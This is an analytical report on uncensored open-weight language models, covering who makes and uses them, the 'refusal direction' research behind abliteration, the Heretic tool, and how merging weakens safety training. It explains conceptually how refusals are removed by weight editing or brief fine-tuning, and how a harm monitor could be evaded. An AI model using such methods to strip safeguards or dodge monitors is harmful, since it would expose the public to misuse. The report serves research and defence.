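"I do not oppose alignment," Hartford told 404 Media. He wants the organization running a model to choose its limits, so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood can each have an AI that suits them. On the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, he suggests that others could add alignment "of any sort" as a separate LoRA. On the page for *dolphin 2.2 70b*, he advises users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service.

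A separate safety layer works for an operator who wants to protect the public, but a person who runs the model alone or builds a tool for fraud has no reason to add one. Hartford also argues that such a layer requires an unaligned model underneath. This is doubtful, because if a few hundred examples can undo a model's refusals, a host can also adjust a safety-trained model to its own rules.

Filtering does not make a model neutral either. Hartford objects to ChatGPT's American and, in his view, progressive outlook, and argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims deserve their own models. Yet his models learned from the ChatGPT answers that passed the filter. Dolphin and the uncensored WizardLM both answered when 404 Media asked about race and intelligence, but Dolphin called claims of a link unscientific, while WizardLM said there was "some evidence". A reader of Hartford's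 essay wondered how he could identify biased answers to delete without introducing his own bias.

Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI data sets, told 404 Media that with open data and models "at least we know more" than with OpenAI's closed systems. This is a reason to publish models and their data, but it doesn't settle whether published models should refuse some requests.

### Who makes the models and who uses them

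Few makers have written as much about their reasons as Hartford. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 producers. Although 61% of these producers had published only one model, 22 accounts were responsible for 31% of the originals. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that production was more concentrated, with the top 5% of producers making 60% of the models.

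One of the busiest producers published 192 originals, 61% of them made from Chinese base models. Another used Heretic, a program that automates the removal of refusals, to modify models from 72 families in 79 days. Only 24% of producers also repackage models for home computers, and other accounts do most of that work. Public records don't show why people uploaded these models. The hundreds who published only one may have been following Hartford's arguments, learning a technique, or trying out a new tool.

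There is even less evidence about users. Of the 1,643 applications on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Only 92, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling. That probably understates demand for these uses, since someone who chats with a character at home has no reason to publish code.

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The malicious category is broad, covering hacking and fraud as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Some security tools in it might have honest uses, but they cannot account for all 411 applications. The collection contained 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators, so even if all of them were classified as malicious,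 at least 145 of the malicious applications did something else.

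## The refusal direction: why a small edit can remove refusals

The makers of Dolphin's Venice Edition reportedly combined fine-tuning with a direct edit of the weights. Such an edit can remove most of a chat model's refusals without further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In the 13 open-weight chat models it covers, refusing depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

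### Activations and directions

As a language model processes text, it calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list at every stage. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries and can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

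Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If a model has a direction for French, its activations lie far along that direction when the text is French and close to zero when it isn't. The direction is a particular mixture of many numbers in the list, so no single number represents French.

Two dimensions are enough to show what removing a direction does. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1, and a harmful request produces the activation (4, 7). To find how far the activation lies along r, multiply the matching entries and add the results: 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8. Removing the direction means subtracting that amount of r:

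(4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The new activation has no component along r, because −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The table shows the same calculation for a harmless request, along with the effect of adding 7 units of r. The last column gives each activation's component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r and represents everything else the model has computed.

| Request | Activation | Along the refusal direction | At right angles to it |
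|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 7) | 8 | −1 |
| Harmful, direction removed | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless | (3, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless, direction removed | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless, 7 units added | (7.2, 4.6) | 8 | 3 |

Neither change affects the last column. Removal erases only the refusal signal. The harmless request changes only slightly because it had little of that signal. The subtraction follows the same rule for every text, so someone can build it into the weights.

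This edit is called abliteration. The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration", according to the Wikipedia article *Ablation (artificial intelligence)*. Ablation is an older research method, named by analogy with biology, in which researchers remove part of a system to learn what that part contributed.

### Turning refusals off and on

A pattern of activity can accompany refusals without causing them. Activity related to weapons, for example, would show up in many refusals because many harmful requests mention weapons. To test for causation, Arditi and colleagues both removed the pattern they had found and added it, in models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

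The researchers first suppressed the refusal direction while the models responded to harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The compliance rate was therefore between 85% and 99%, depending on the measure. Some responses evidently contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything classified as harmful, perhaps because they were vague or off topic.

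Then they added the direction while the models answered harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) later got the same effect in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, where, in the most effective case, their version of the intervention made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless request in the test. The two tests together are strong evidence that the direction causes refusal. If it were only a by-product of refusing, adding it while a model answered a request for a recipe should have had no effect.

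The modified models mostly scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but they scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in newer models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Removing the direction lowered the score from 52.8 to 48.7 for Llama 3 8B and from 61.1 to 52.8 for Gemma 2 9B. They also found a different refusal direction whose removal lowered these scores less, so part of the loss came from an imprecise choice of direction.

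After the edit, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat gave harmful responses to about 80% of requests, but to only about 23% when it also received Meta's default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. A written instruction can apparently trigger refusals that the edit doesn't prevent. This offers little protection in practice, since whoever runs a modified copy also writes the system prompt. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

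### Why safety training leaves so compact a trace

Meta's expensive safety training covered everything from fraud to nerve agents, yet its effect depends on one direction. Part of the explanation is that the training didn't have to create this direction. Arditi and colleagues found it in pretrained models that had not yet learned to behave as chat assistants. Safety training seems to have tied this existing signal more firmly to refusing, which fits the evidence that the pretrained Llama 2 could already continue a refusal.

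The way training adjusts weights also favors a shared signal. Suppose the training examples cover ten kinds of harm equally. A change that helps the model refuse only malware requests is reinforced by one example in ten, while a change that helps it refuse all ten kinds is reinforced by every example and so grows faster. Once the shared change is strong enough to produce refusals of all ten kinds, the model makes few mistakes on the training examples, which leaves little pressure to learn anything more specific. The usual penalty for straying from the original model also discourages more extensive changes.

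Whether an ordinary chat model refuses depends largely on the opening words of its reply, and the strength of a single signal can determine which of two openings it produces. The content of a good answer can't depend on one signal alone, because an answer about chemistry, for example, draws on many facts.

This explains why a developer who trains a model only to give the right response, and never tests it with part of the model removed, would tend to get a compact refusal mechanism. It doesn't prove that safety training must produce a single direction.

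### One direction, several, or a cone

The 2024 tests showed that changing one direction was enough to switch refusals on or off in most cases, but they could not rule out that other directions would also work. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found regions of directions that control refusal.

They describe these regions as cones. For example, two arrows at right angles, b₁ and b₂, may each control refusal. Their mixtures λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where neither amount λ is negative and at least one is positive, fill the wedge between them. If every mixture also controls refusal, the wedge is a two-dimensional cone containing infinitely many such directions. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the smaller models, many directions within the larger cones had only a weak effect.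 The effect was stronger in bigger models, possibly because their activations have more entries. Each activation has 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight one.

The directions in a cone could still belong to one mechanism even if they are at right angles to each other, despite what the table above might suggest. Later stages of the model mix the activations in complicated ways, so removing one direction early on can weaken another at right angles to it further along. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, and then set a stricter condition under which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the model. Several directions met the condition and still affected refusals, though each new one they found tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than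 removing one, so these directions probably have partly different functions. The researchers caution that there may be others they did not find.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6), and a few were nearly at right angles. Yet adding or subtracting any of these directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The paper explains this by a core that all refusals share, with additional features for each kind that shape how the model words them.

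*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division in Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers removed one component of the refusal direction, some responses changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A grader that searches for "I cannot" would miss some of those refusals, which is another reason to be careful with counts of stock phrases.

"A single direction" is therefore too simple a description of how models refuse. The claim that matters most for open-weight models, that a small edit can remove refusals, has held up better. Refusal can involve many directions and still be easy to weaken if most of the effect depends on a component they share.

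### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that recognizing harm and refusing are largely separate in Llama 2-Chat 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. A model modified as in the 2024 result may therefore still recognize harmful requests as harmful.

Researchers found a second direction whose strength tracks whether a request is harmful. To separate its role from that of the refusal direction, they replaced the request for help with a prompt that described what a user wanted to do and asked whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "No" is a typical opening for a refusal, but here it meant that the request was safe.

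When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the models tended to switch their answer to "Certainly", as they would for a dangerous request. With the refusal direction added instead, the models generally kept answering "No". The refusal direction thus made a negative reply more likely without changing the models' assessment of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

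The separation between the harm and refusal signals also helps explain why models refuse some harmless requests. The model's activations usually still placed these requests among the harmless ones, but it may have reacted to an alarming word, as in a question about how to "kill the lights". With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal remained strong. Persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harm signal as well.

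Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the signal in their activations that marks a request as harmful barely changed. In these experiments, the models mainly lost the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it.

Neither result shows that a model's values are encoded in one direction. A model has many dispositions besides refusing, such as how it treats a grieving user or whether it admits a mistake, and removing refusals doesn't test them. Arditi and colleagues leave open what their direction means, and the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it.

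Like fine-tuning on a few examples, removing the refusal direction only releases harmful knowledge the model already has. That knowledge isn't stored in the direction itself. If it were, removing the direction would leave the model unable to answer harmful requests, and adding it would make the model give information about poisons, when in fact it makes the model refuse.

### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

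Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering affects whether it refuses. They used four models and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each. Answers that followed the same chain of thought varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall, so the chain of thought influenced whether the model refused.

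The researchers then looked at prompts where the reasoning made the most difference. In a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often nearly settled the outcome, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The opening of the reasoning seems to matter in this model much as the opening of the answer does in Llama 2-Chat. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled more gradually, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety rules, whereas the small Llama model had no documented safety training of its own.

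Suppressing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, so a model that had scored 80 would then score between 56 and 76. Refusing and reasoning evidently overlap more in these models than in ordinary chat models. But the losses may be partly due to the particular method, and automated tools such as Heretic search for edits that do less damage.

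Many recent models, including gpt-oss-20b, are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested whether changing a single expert would be enough to remove refusals. In each of three models, it changed only the expert whose own direction most resembled the overall refusal direction. This achieved on average 60% of the success of the full intervention. Refusal in these models is therefore spread beyond any one expert, and partly beyond the experts, but the full intervention still worked.

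### Using the finding for defense

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that reads the harm signal while the model processes a request and flags harmful requests before the model answers. It needs no second model and adds little computing time. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model from Meta, on harmful requests that the chat models had accepted. Latent Guard caught 94% of the requests accepted by Llama 2, 59% of those accepted by Llama 3 and 55% of those accepted by Qwen2, compared with 46%, 37% and 59% for Llama Guard 3.

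Latent Guard's advantage was larger for persuasive jailbreaks. With Qwen2, it detected 75% of them, compared with 18% for Llama Guard, although Llama Guard did much better on another type of jailbreak. Because fine-tuning barely changed the harm signal, Latent Guard should keep working on a model that no longer refuses. That would help a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. However, the fine-tuning test was narrow, and someone who knew about the monitor might train the model to hide the signal. A person running a modified copy at home can also leave the monitor out.

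Developers can also use the finding in training. Wollschläger and colleagues mention adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training so that it learns to refuse anyway. If the attack suppresses one refusal direction, training may lead the model to develop other ways of refusing. Spreading refusal over several independent mechanisms would make a simple edit less effective, and removing them all might do more damage to the model's abilities.

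But the researchers who found several independent directions could also remove them together, and fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to find a direction at all.

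## Heretic: automated removal and the time from release to modified copy

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small edit could remove most of a chat model's refusals, but a person had to know how a language model works internally, find the refusal direction in its activations, and write code to change the weights. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, finds the direction and changes the weights automatically, so users don't need to understand the edit. Its author was Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German mathematician and software developer who died in November 2026. The program tries to weaken refusals while disturbing the model's other abilities as little as possible, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of an obituary from the German technology site heise.

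### What automation changed

Producers adopted Heretic almost at once. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs survey of Hugging Face, counts no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals (newly modified models, as opposed to repackaged copies). Producers published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

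Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If 132 Heretic models were 55.5% of November's output, producers made about 106 others that month, more than the old average for all methods combined. If Heretic's share stayed at its first-quarter 2026 level of 54% throughout the four and a half months, about 155 originals a month came from other or unknown methods. Interest in uncensored models may have been growing anyway, or there may have been more good models to modify.

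However, some of those other models may also have been made with Heretic. 10a Labs had to rely on uploaders' descriptions, which gave no indication of the technique for 21% of all originals. For another 17%, the descriptions indicated abliteration but not the particular tool.

The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About 29 new producers appeared each month before Heretic and about 92 a month afterwards. Heretic's users were also more likely to keep publishing. Just under half (48.7%) had published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic users averaged 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for users of TransformerLens, a research library for studying a model's internals, and 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Heretic users reached that average in less than five months, though some were probably experienced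 producers who had switched tools.

A larger supply of modified models does not necessarily lead to more use. New GitHub applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation rather than to a larger supply. That seems plausible, because someone who can already choose among dozens of modified versions of a model gains little from another. Automation matters more for a newly released model that has no modified version yet.

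### Counting copies and downloads

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News. The 6,000 presumably include many repackaged copies, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of every kind by early March. NPR also cites NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those modified by other methods.

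Weidmann's own count covered only models made with Heretic. He told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total, according to The Insider's *FT*. Dr. Web's *Heretic-Tool*, a German article, dates the Financial Times investigation to May 25, 2026. Weidmann later put the downloads at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics.

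Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one person may fetch several versions of a model, automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, and some people never run what they download. The May figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, but many models on Hugging Face are little used, so a few popular ones probably account for most of the total. Even if only a small fraction of the 13 million downloads represent separate users, these models would have reached far more people than the thousand or so who make them.

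There is much less evidence of what those people do. NPR's report describes a member of a chat room supporting the Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted help with scam calls and another recommended Heretic. The chat room member's claim is unverified and doesn't identify the tool, and the forum post is only a recommendation, so neither shows that Heretic helped anyone commit a crime. But the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because the developer gets no record of conversations with a model running on a private computer.

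### Weidmann's case for the tool

Hartford, the maker of Dolphin, defended uncensored models mainly as a matter of ownership. Weidmann was more concerned with who controls information. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, it would "lock in power structure forever".

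His worry about power is partly justified. A company can run its own model without the safeguards it applies to the public version, and a government with skilled staff can remove an open-weight model's refusals without Heretic. If refusals restrain only people without expertise, they do little to stop the actors who could cause the most harm. But Heretic doesn't make access equal. The most capable open models need expensive servers, so removing their refusals helps well-funded groups first. Giving everyone the same unrestricted tool also doesn't protect people from others who use it against them.

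Weidmann also compared AI to a search engine and said criminals use models as they use other tools. The comparison holds fairly well when a model only repeats what is on a public web page, but less well when the model adapts the information to one person's plan, answers follow-up questions, or corrects mistakes. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR about a different concern. Some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which a list of search results doesn't offer, and he thought this could draw an isolated person further in.

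Models without guardrails also have defensible uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might use them to simulate attacks. These uses are a good argument for letting some people have such models, but not necessarily everyone. A police force could also remove a model's refusals itself.

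Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face took down abliterated models. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project announced that it had removed its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. Techyon's text is a repost of a Reddit thread and gives only the project's side. If it is accurate, Meta could make the project take down its own files, but the notice would not have affected files on other people's accounts.

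Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* reports that Weidmann archived Heretic in November 2026 and left its future development to the open-source community. In his final post about it, he warned that control over AI models could become a question of freedom of thought as well as of expression. Archiving the project doesn't disable the program, so people who have a copy can go on using and changing it, as they can with an open-weight model.

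### How soon does a modified copy appear?

News reports often say that a new model lost its safeguards within minutes or hours. This may refer to the time from release until someone announces a modified copy, until someone shows that the copy works, or until people can run it on ordinary hardware. Readers can also easily mistake the time the edit takes to run for a delay after release.

In the best-known example of a fast announcement, Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its public release in the spring of 2026. This account comes from Akerman, an American law firm that summarized the investigation for clients. He had the skill and a tool ready, so the claim is believable, but he was also promoting the tool.

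The newspaper's own tests involved older models. Its journalist used Heretic to modify Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, and the modified model answered questions that the original refused, including some about biological agents and malware. A modified Gemma 3 also gave dangerous answers. The ten-minute figure covers only the edit, as Meta had published Llama 3.3 in December 2024, almost a year and a half earlier. The test also provides no direct evidence about Gemma 4, although most summaries present the two claims side by side.

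A few harmful answers are enough to show that an edit weakened a model's refusals, but measuring the compliance rate and checking the copy's general skills take much longer than making the copy. A claim that a model was "cracked in 90 minutes" therefore usually means that by then someone had a modified copy they believed worked.

The table gives the earliest datable evidence for six major releases. "Not found" marks a missing date or test and doesn't mean no copy exists.

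| Model | Weights published | Earliest datable modification | Interval | Did anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | October 2023, research copies | Under 3 months | Yes, several teams |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | June 2024, experiment by Arditi and colleagues | About 2 months | Yes, for refusals and general skills |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | July 2026, research experiment | About a year | Yes, in the experiment |
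| gpt-oss | August 2025 | By the end of 2025, research experiment | Under 5 months | Yes, in the experiment |
| Gemma 4 | Spring 2026 | Release day, by Weidmann's account | 90 minutes | Not found |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | Not found | Unknown | Not found |

The gpt-oss entry refers to the work of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who suppressed a refusal direction in the 20-billion-weight version. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups were studying how refusals work, and their results don't show when the first modified copy became public.

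The rows of the table measure different things, so they do not show that the delay fell from nearly three months in 2023 to 90 minutes in 2026. The dates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are those of papers, which researchers publish only after weeks or months of testing and writing, while the date for Gemma 4 is that of an untested announcement. Hobbyists had certainly modified Llama 2 before some of the papers came out, because Gade and colleagues compared their own version with a hobbyist one that was already popular. Except for Gemma 4, every interval is an upper limit, and the true ones may be much shorter.

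Heretic increased the number of people who can remove a model's refusals, but it did not make the edit itself dramatically faster. In 2024 Volkov had already removed the refusals from each Llama 3 model in under an hour, so a prepared expert could probably have modified a new model on its release day even then. Schwartz told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. A new model might go unmodified for a while if only ten people could do the work, but with hundreds of active producers, someone will probably modify a popular release soon after it comes out.

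An unusual design could still cause a delay, because automated tools have to support a model's internal structure before they can edit it. Moonshot says Kimi K3, its successor to K2, has a new architecture. But the company also published parts of its infrastructure with the weights, including code for running the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers publish such code so that others can use and adapt the model. It should also help anyone adapting a tool like Heretic, so any protection from a new design is likely to be temporary.

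The time to a modified copy is counted from the release of the weights, which may be later than the model's launch. Moonshot introduced K3 as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. During those roughly eleven days, it could have changed the model's behavior for every user at once. A developer can use such a period to have outsiders look for weaknesses, but it can't count on any fixed period of safety after the weights are released.

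### Does size protect a model?

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 350 times as many as the smaller Llama 3 model. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that it was the largest open model when it came out. Almost nobody can run K3 at home, so its size may help prevent misuse that safety training cannot.

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. The table does not include the extra memory a model needs while running.

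| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits per weight | Memory at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smaller version | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3, larger version | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

A good laptop can hold the smallest of these models if the model is compressed. Even at 4 bits, the larger Llama 3 needs more memory than a typical high-end consumer graphics card has, and Kimi K3 would fill 18 server processors with 80 GB of memory each. Schwartz's $400 laptop is therefore realistic for small models but not for the most capable ones.

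K2 is a mixture of experts and uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, as The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* explains. This cuts calculation by about 97%, but it doesn't shrink the files, and the next token may need different experts. An owner could keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk, but replies would be very slow.

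Producers seem to favor small models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models and repackaged copies in its survey had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, a range that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. This fits the idea that size discourages modification, but it isn't strong evidence, because people who want a model for private use would choose small ones anyway. The survey ended before K3 came out.

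Someone making a modified copy of K3 needs a large machine only until the job is done, while someone using the copy needs enough memory for as long as they run it. If renting an 80 GB processor costs $2.50 an hour, the 70 needed to hold K3 at 16 bits cost $4,200 a day. Few hobbyists would spend that on an experiment, but a company or a criminal group could, and others could download the modified copy once any one of them published it.

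There is little sign so far that a model's size also protects it by making its refusals harder to remove cleanly. Fine-tuning and weight editing both worked on models of about 70 billion weights, and the Kimi K2 experiments extended this kind of work to a model with a trillion. Whether a modified K3 would work well would still have to be tested, because removing refusals can damage a model's reasoning. A badly modified K3 might be less useful than a much smaller model.

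A model's size limits how many people can run a stripped copy privately. This matters for some kinds of misuse, because a person planning an attack alone may not want to rent a rack of servers in their own name. But the protection weakens as memory gets cheaper and smaller models improve. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites. If small models also keep improving, people will eventually be able to get K3's present abilities from a machine that fits on a desk.

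The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its hacking ability. Moonshot described the model as belonging to the 3-trillion-parameter class, so it evidently doesn't regard size as a sufficient safeguard.

The simplest way around the hardware problem is for one operator to run a large modified model and sell access to it, so that customers need only a browser and an account. Venice already offers a version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model, modified with Heretic, and the same arrangement would work for a much larger model if enough people were willing to pay. But authorities can contact the owner of a hosted service and shut down its servers or payments, which they can't do when people run smaller models at home.

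## Merged and compressed models: safety lost without anyone aiming at it

Unlike Hartford and Weidmann, who set out to remove refusals, people who merge or compress models usually have other goals, such as better mathematics or a smaller file. Their changes can still weaken safety training, and users get less warning because a maker who never thought about refusals has no reason to mention them.

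### Merging as arithmetic

Merging works best on models that started from the same pretrained model, because each weight in one then has a counterpart in the other to average it with. Suppose a pretrained model has only two weights, (1, 1). One developer trains it to chat and to refuse harmful requests, which moves the weights to (1, 3). Another trains it on mathematics and gets (5, 1). The average is

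((1 + 5) / 2, (3 + 1) / 2) = (3, 2)

The chat training had raised the second weight by 2, and the mathematics training had raised the first by 4. The merge keeps half of each change, so the second weight ends up only 1 higher than it started. The merged model still refuses if a rise of 1 is enough to make it refuse, but not if it takes a rise of 1.5. When five models are averaged and only one of them learned to refuse, a fifth of that change remains. Real models have billions of weights and the changes overlap, so the outcome has to be tested.

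Hobbyists like merging because it needs no training and, in its simple forms, no data. It can also raise benchmark scores. *Model soups* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model could improve accuracy. But someone who tries twenty merges and keeps the one with the best score may never notice that it refuses harmful requests less often.

### Weak and strong ingredients

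*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a poorly aligned model's lack of safety along with its skills. The paper proposes generating examples of both safe behavior and each skill, then choosing the proportions of the merge so that the result does well on both. Hammoud and colleagues reported merged models that were both skilled and safe, but hobbyists will take this extra step only if they care about refusals.

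Merging a safe model with an unsafe one doesn't always produce an unsafe model. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a Gemma model with 1 billion weights. They trained one to refuse jailbreaks, and it refused 88.0% of them. They trained the other to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and it refused only 0.8% of the jailbreaks, although nobody had trained it to be harmful. When they merged the two in equal parts, using four standard methods, the resulting models refused between 81.1% and 85.3%. But the merged models almost entirely lost the grading skill, with accuracy falling from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

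The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. As a result, the refusing model's weights had moved four to five times farther from the original than the grading model's in every layer, and the change was still large after merging halved it. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, it declined 77.0% of jailbreaks before merging. Three of the merges then declined between 58.8% and 69.2%, and the fourth declined 29.2%, hardly more than the original Gemma's 28.7%.

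The experiment tested only one pair of very small models, and the retrained refusing model was weaker to begin with, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the size of the weight changes. But it suggests why merges vary so much. A mathematics model that trained for a long time could override light safety training, even if nothing in its own training concerned refusals. The merges with strong refusals also rejected more harmless requests. The first four declined between 19% and 27% of them, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

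Some people merge a chat model with its own pretrained base, for instance to make it less overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, varying the base model's share from 10% to 90%. As that share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell toward the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen. The merged models lost some of their restraint without gaining dangerous knowledge, as one would expect if safety training mostly leaves that knowledge in place.

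The paper argues that these merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and a merge is at least as safe as its base. This is a fair point about determined wrongdoers, who can use the base model anyway, but it is less convincing for everyone else. A merge may keep the chat model's ability to follow instructions while losing its refusals, which would make it easier to misuse than a base model that only continues text. The argument also does not cover merges with an uncensored model, or users who expected the original refusals.

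### Repair by merging

Averaging models can dilute safety training, but it can also restore some of it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) addresses the accidental losses that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data. It averages the fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning, and reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task without extra safety data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) merges only the layers that have drifted away from safe behavior.

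Other work is more cautious. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights and finds that merging for better alignment can degrade the text a model produces, even when its overall scores seem to improve. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that ordinary merges give some borderline answers that are too mildly toxic for a filter to catch but noticeably different from those of the safe source model. Its method keeps the merge close to the source model, apparently without copying that model's worst flaws, such as refusing to discuss any protest. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that subtracting the change that made a model safe can recover an unsafe one.

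All of these repairs require a copy of the safe parent, so someone has to know which model that was.

### Merges on Hugging Face and their lost ancestors

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs counted 547 merges among the 12,360 Hugging Face entries that it linked to the removal of safeguards. Most involved Llama or Mistral models. The company found its candidates mainly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and by going through the accounts of known producers. The count therefore probably misses merges that lost their refusals by accident and whose makers never used such words.

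Merging may also make an uncensored model more compliant. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models, and the one that complied most often was a merge. One of the models merged into it was also tested and refused more often. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make such models less safe. That is plausible, but the merge's maker had also used abliteration, and a single case can't separate the two effects.

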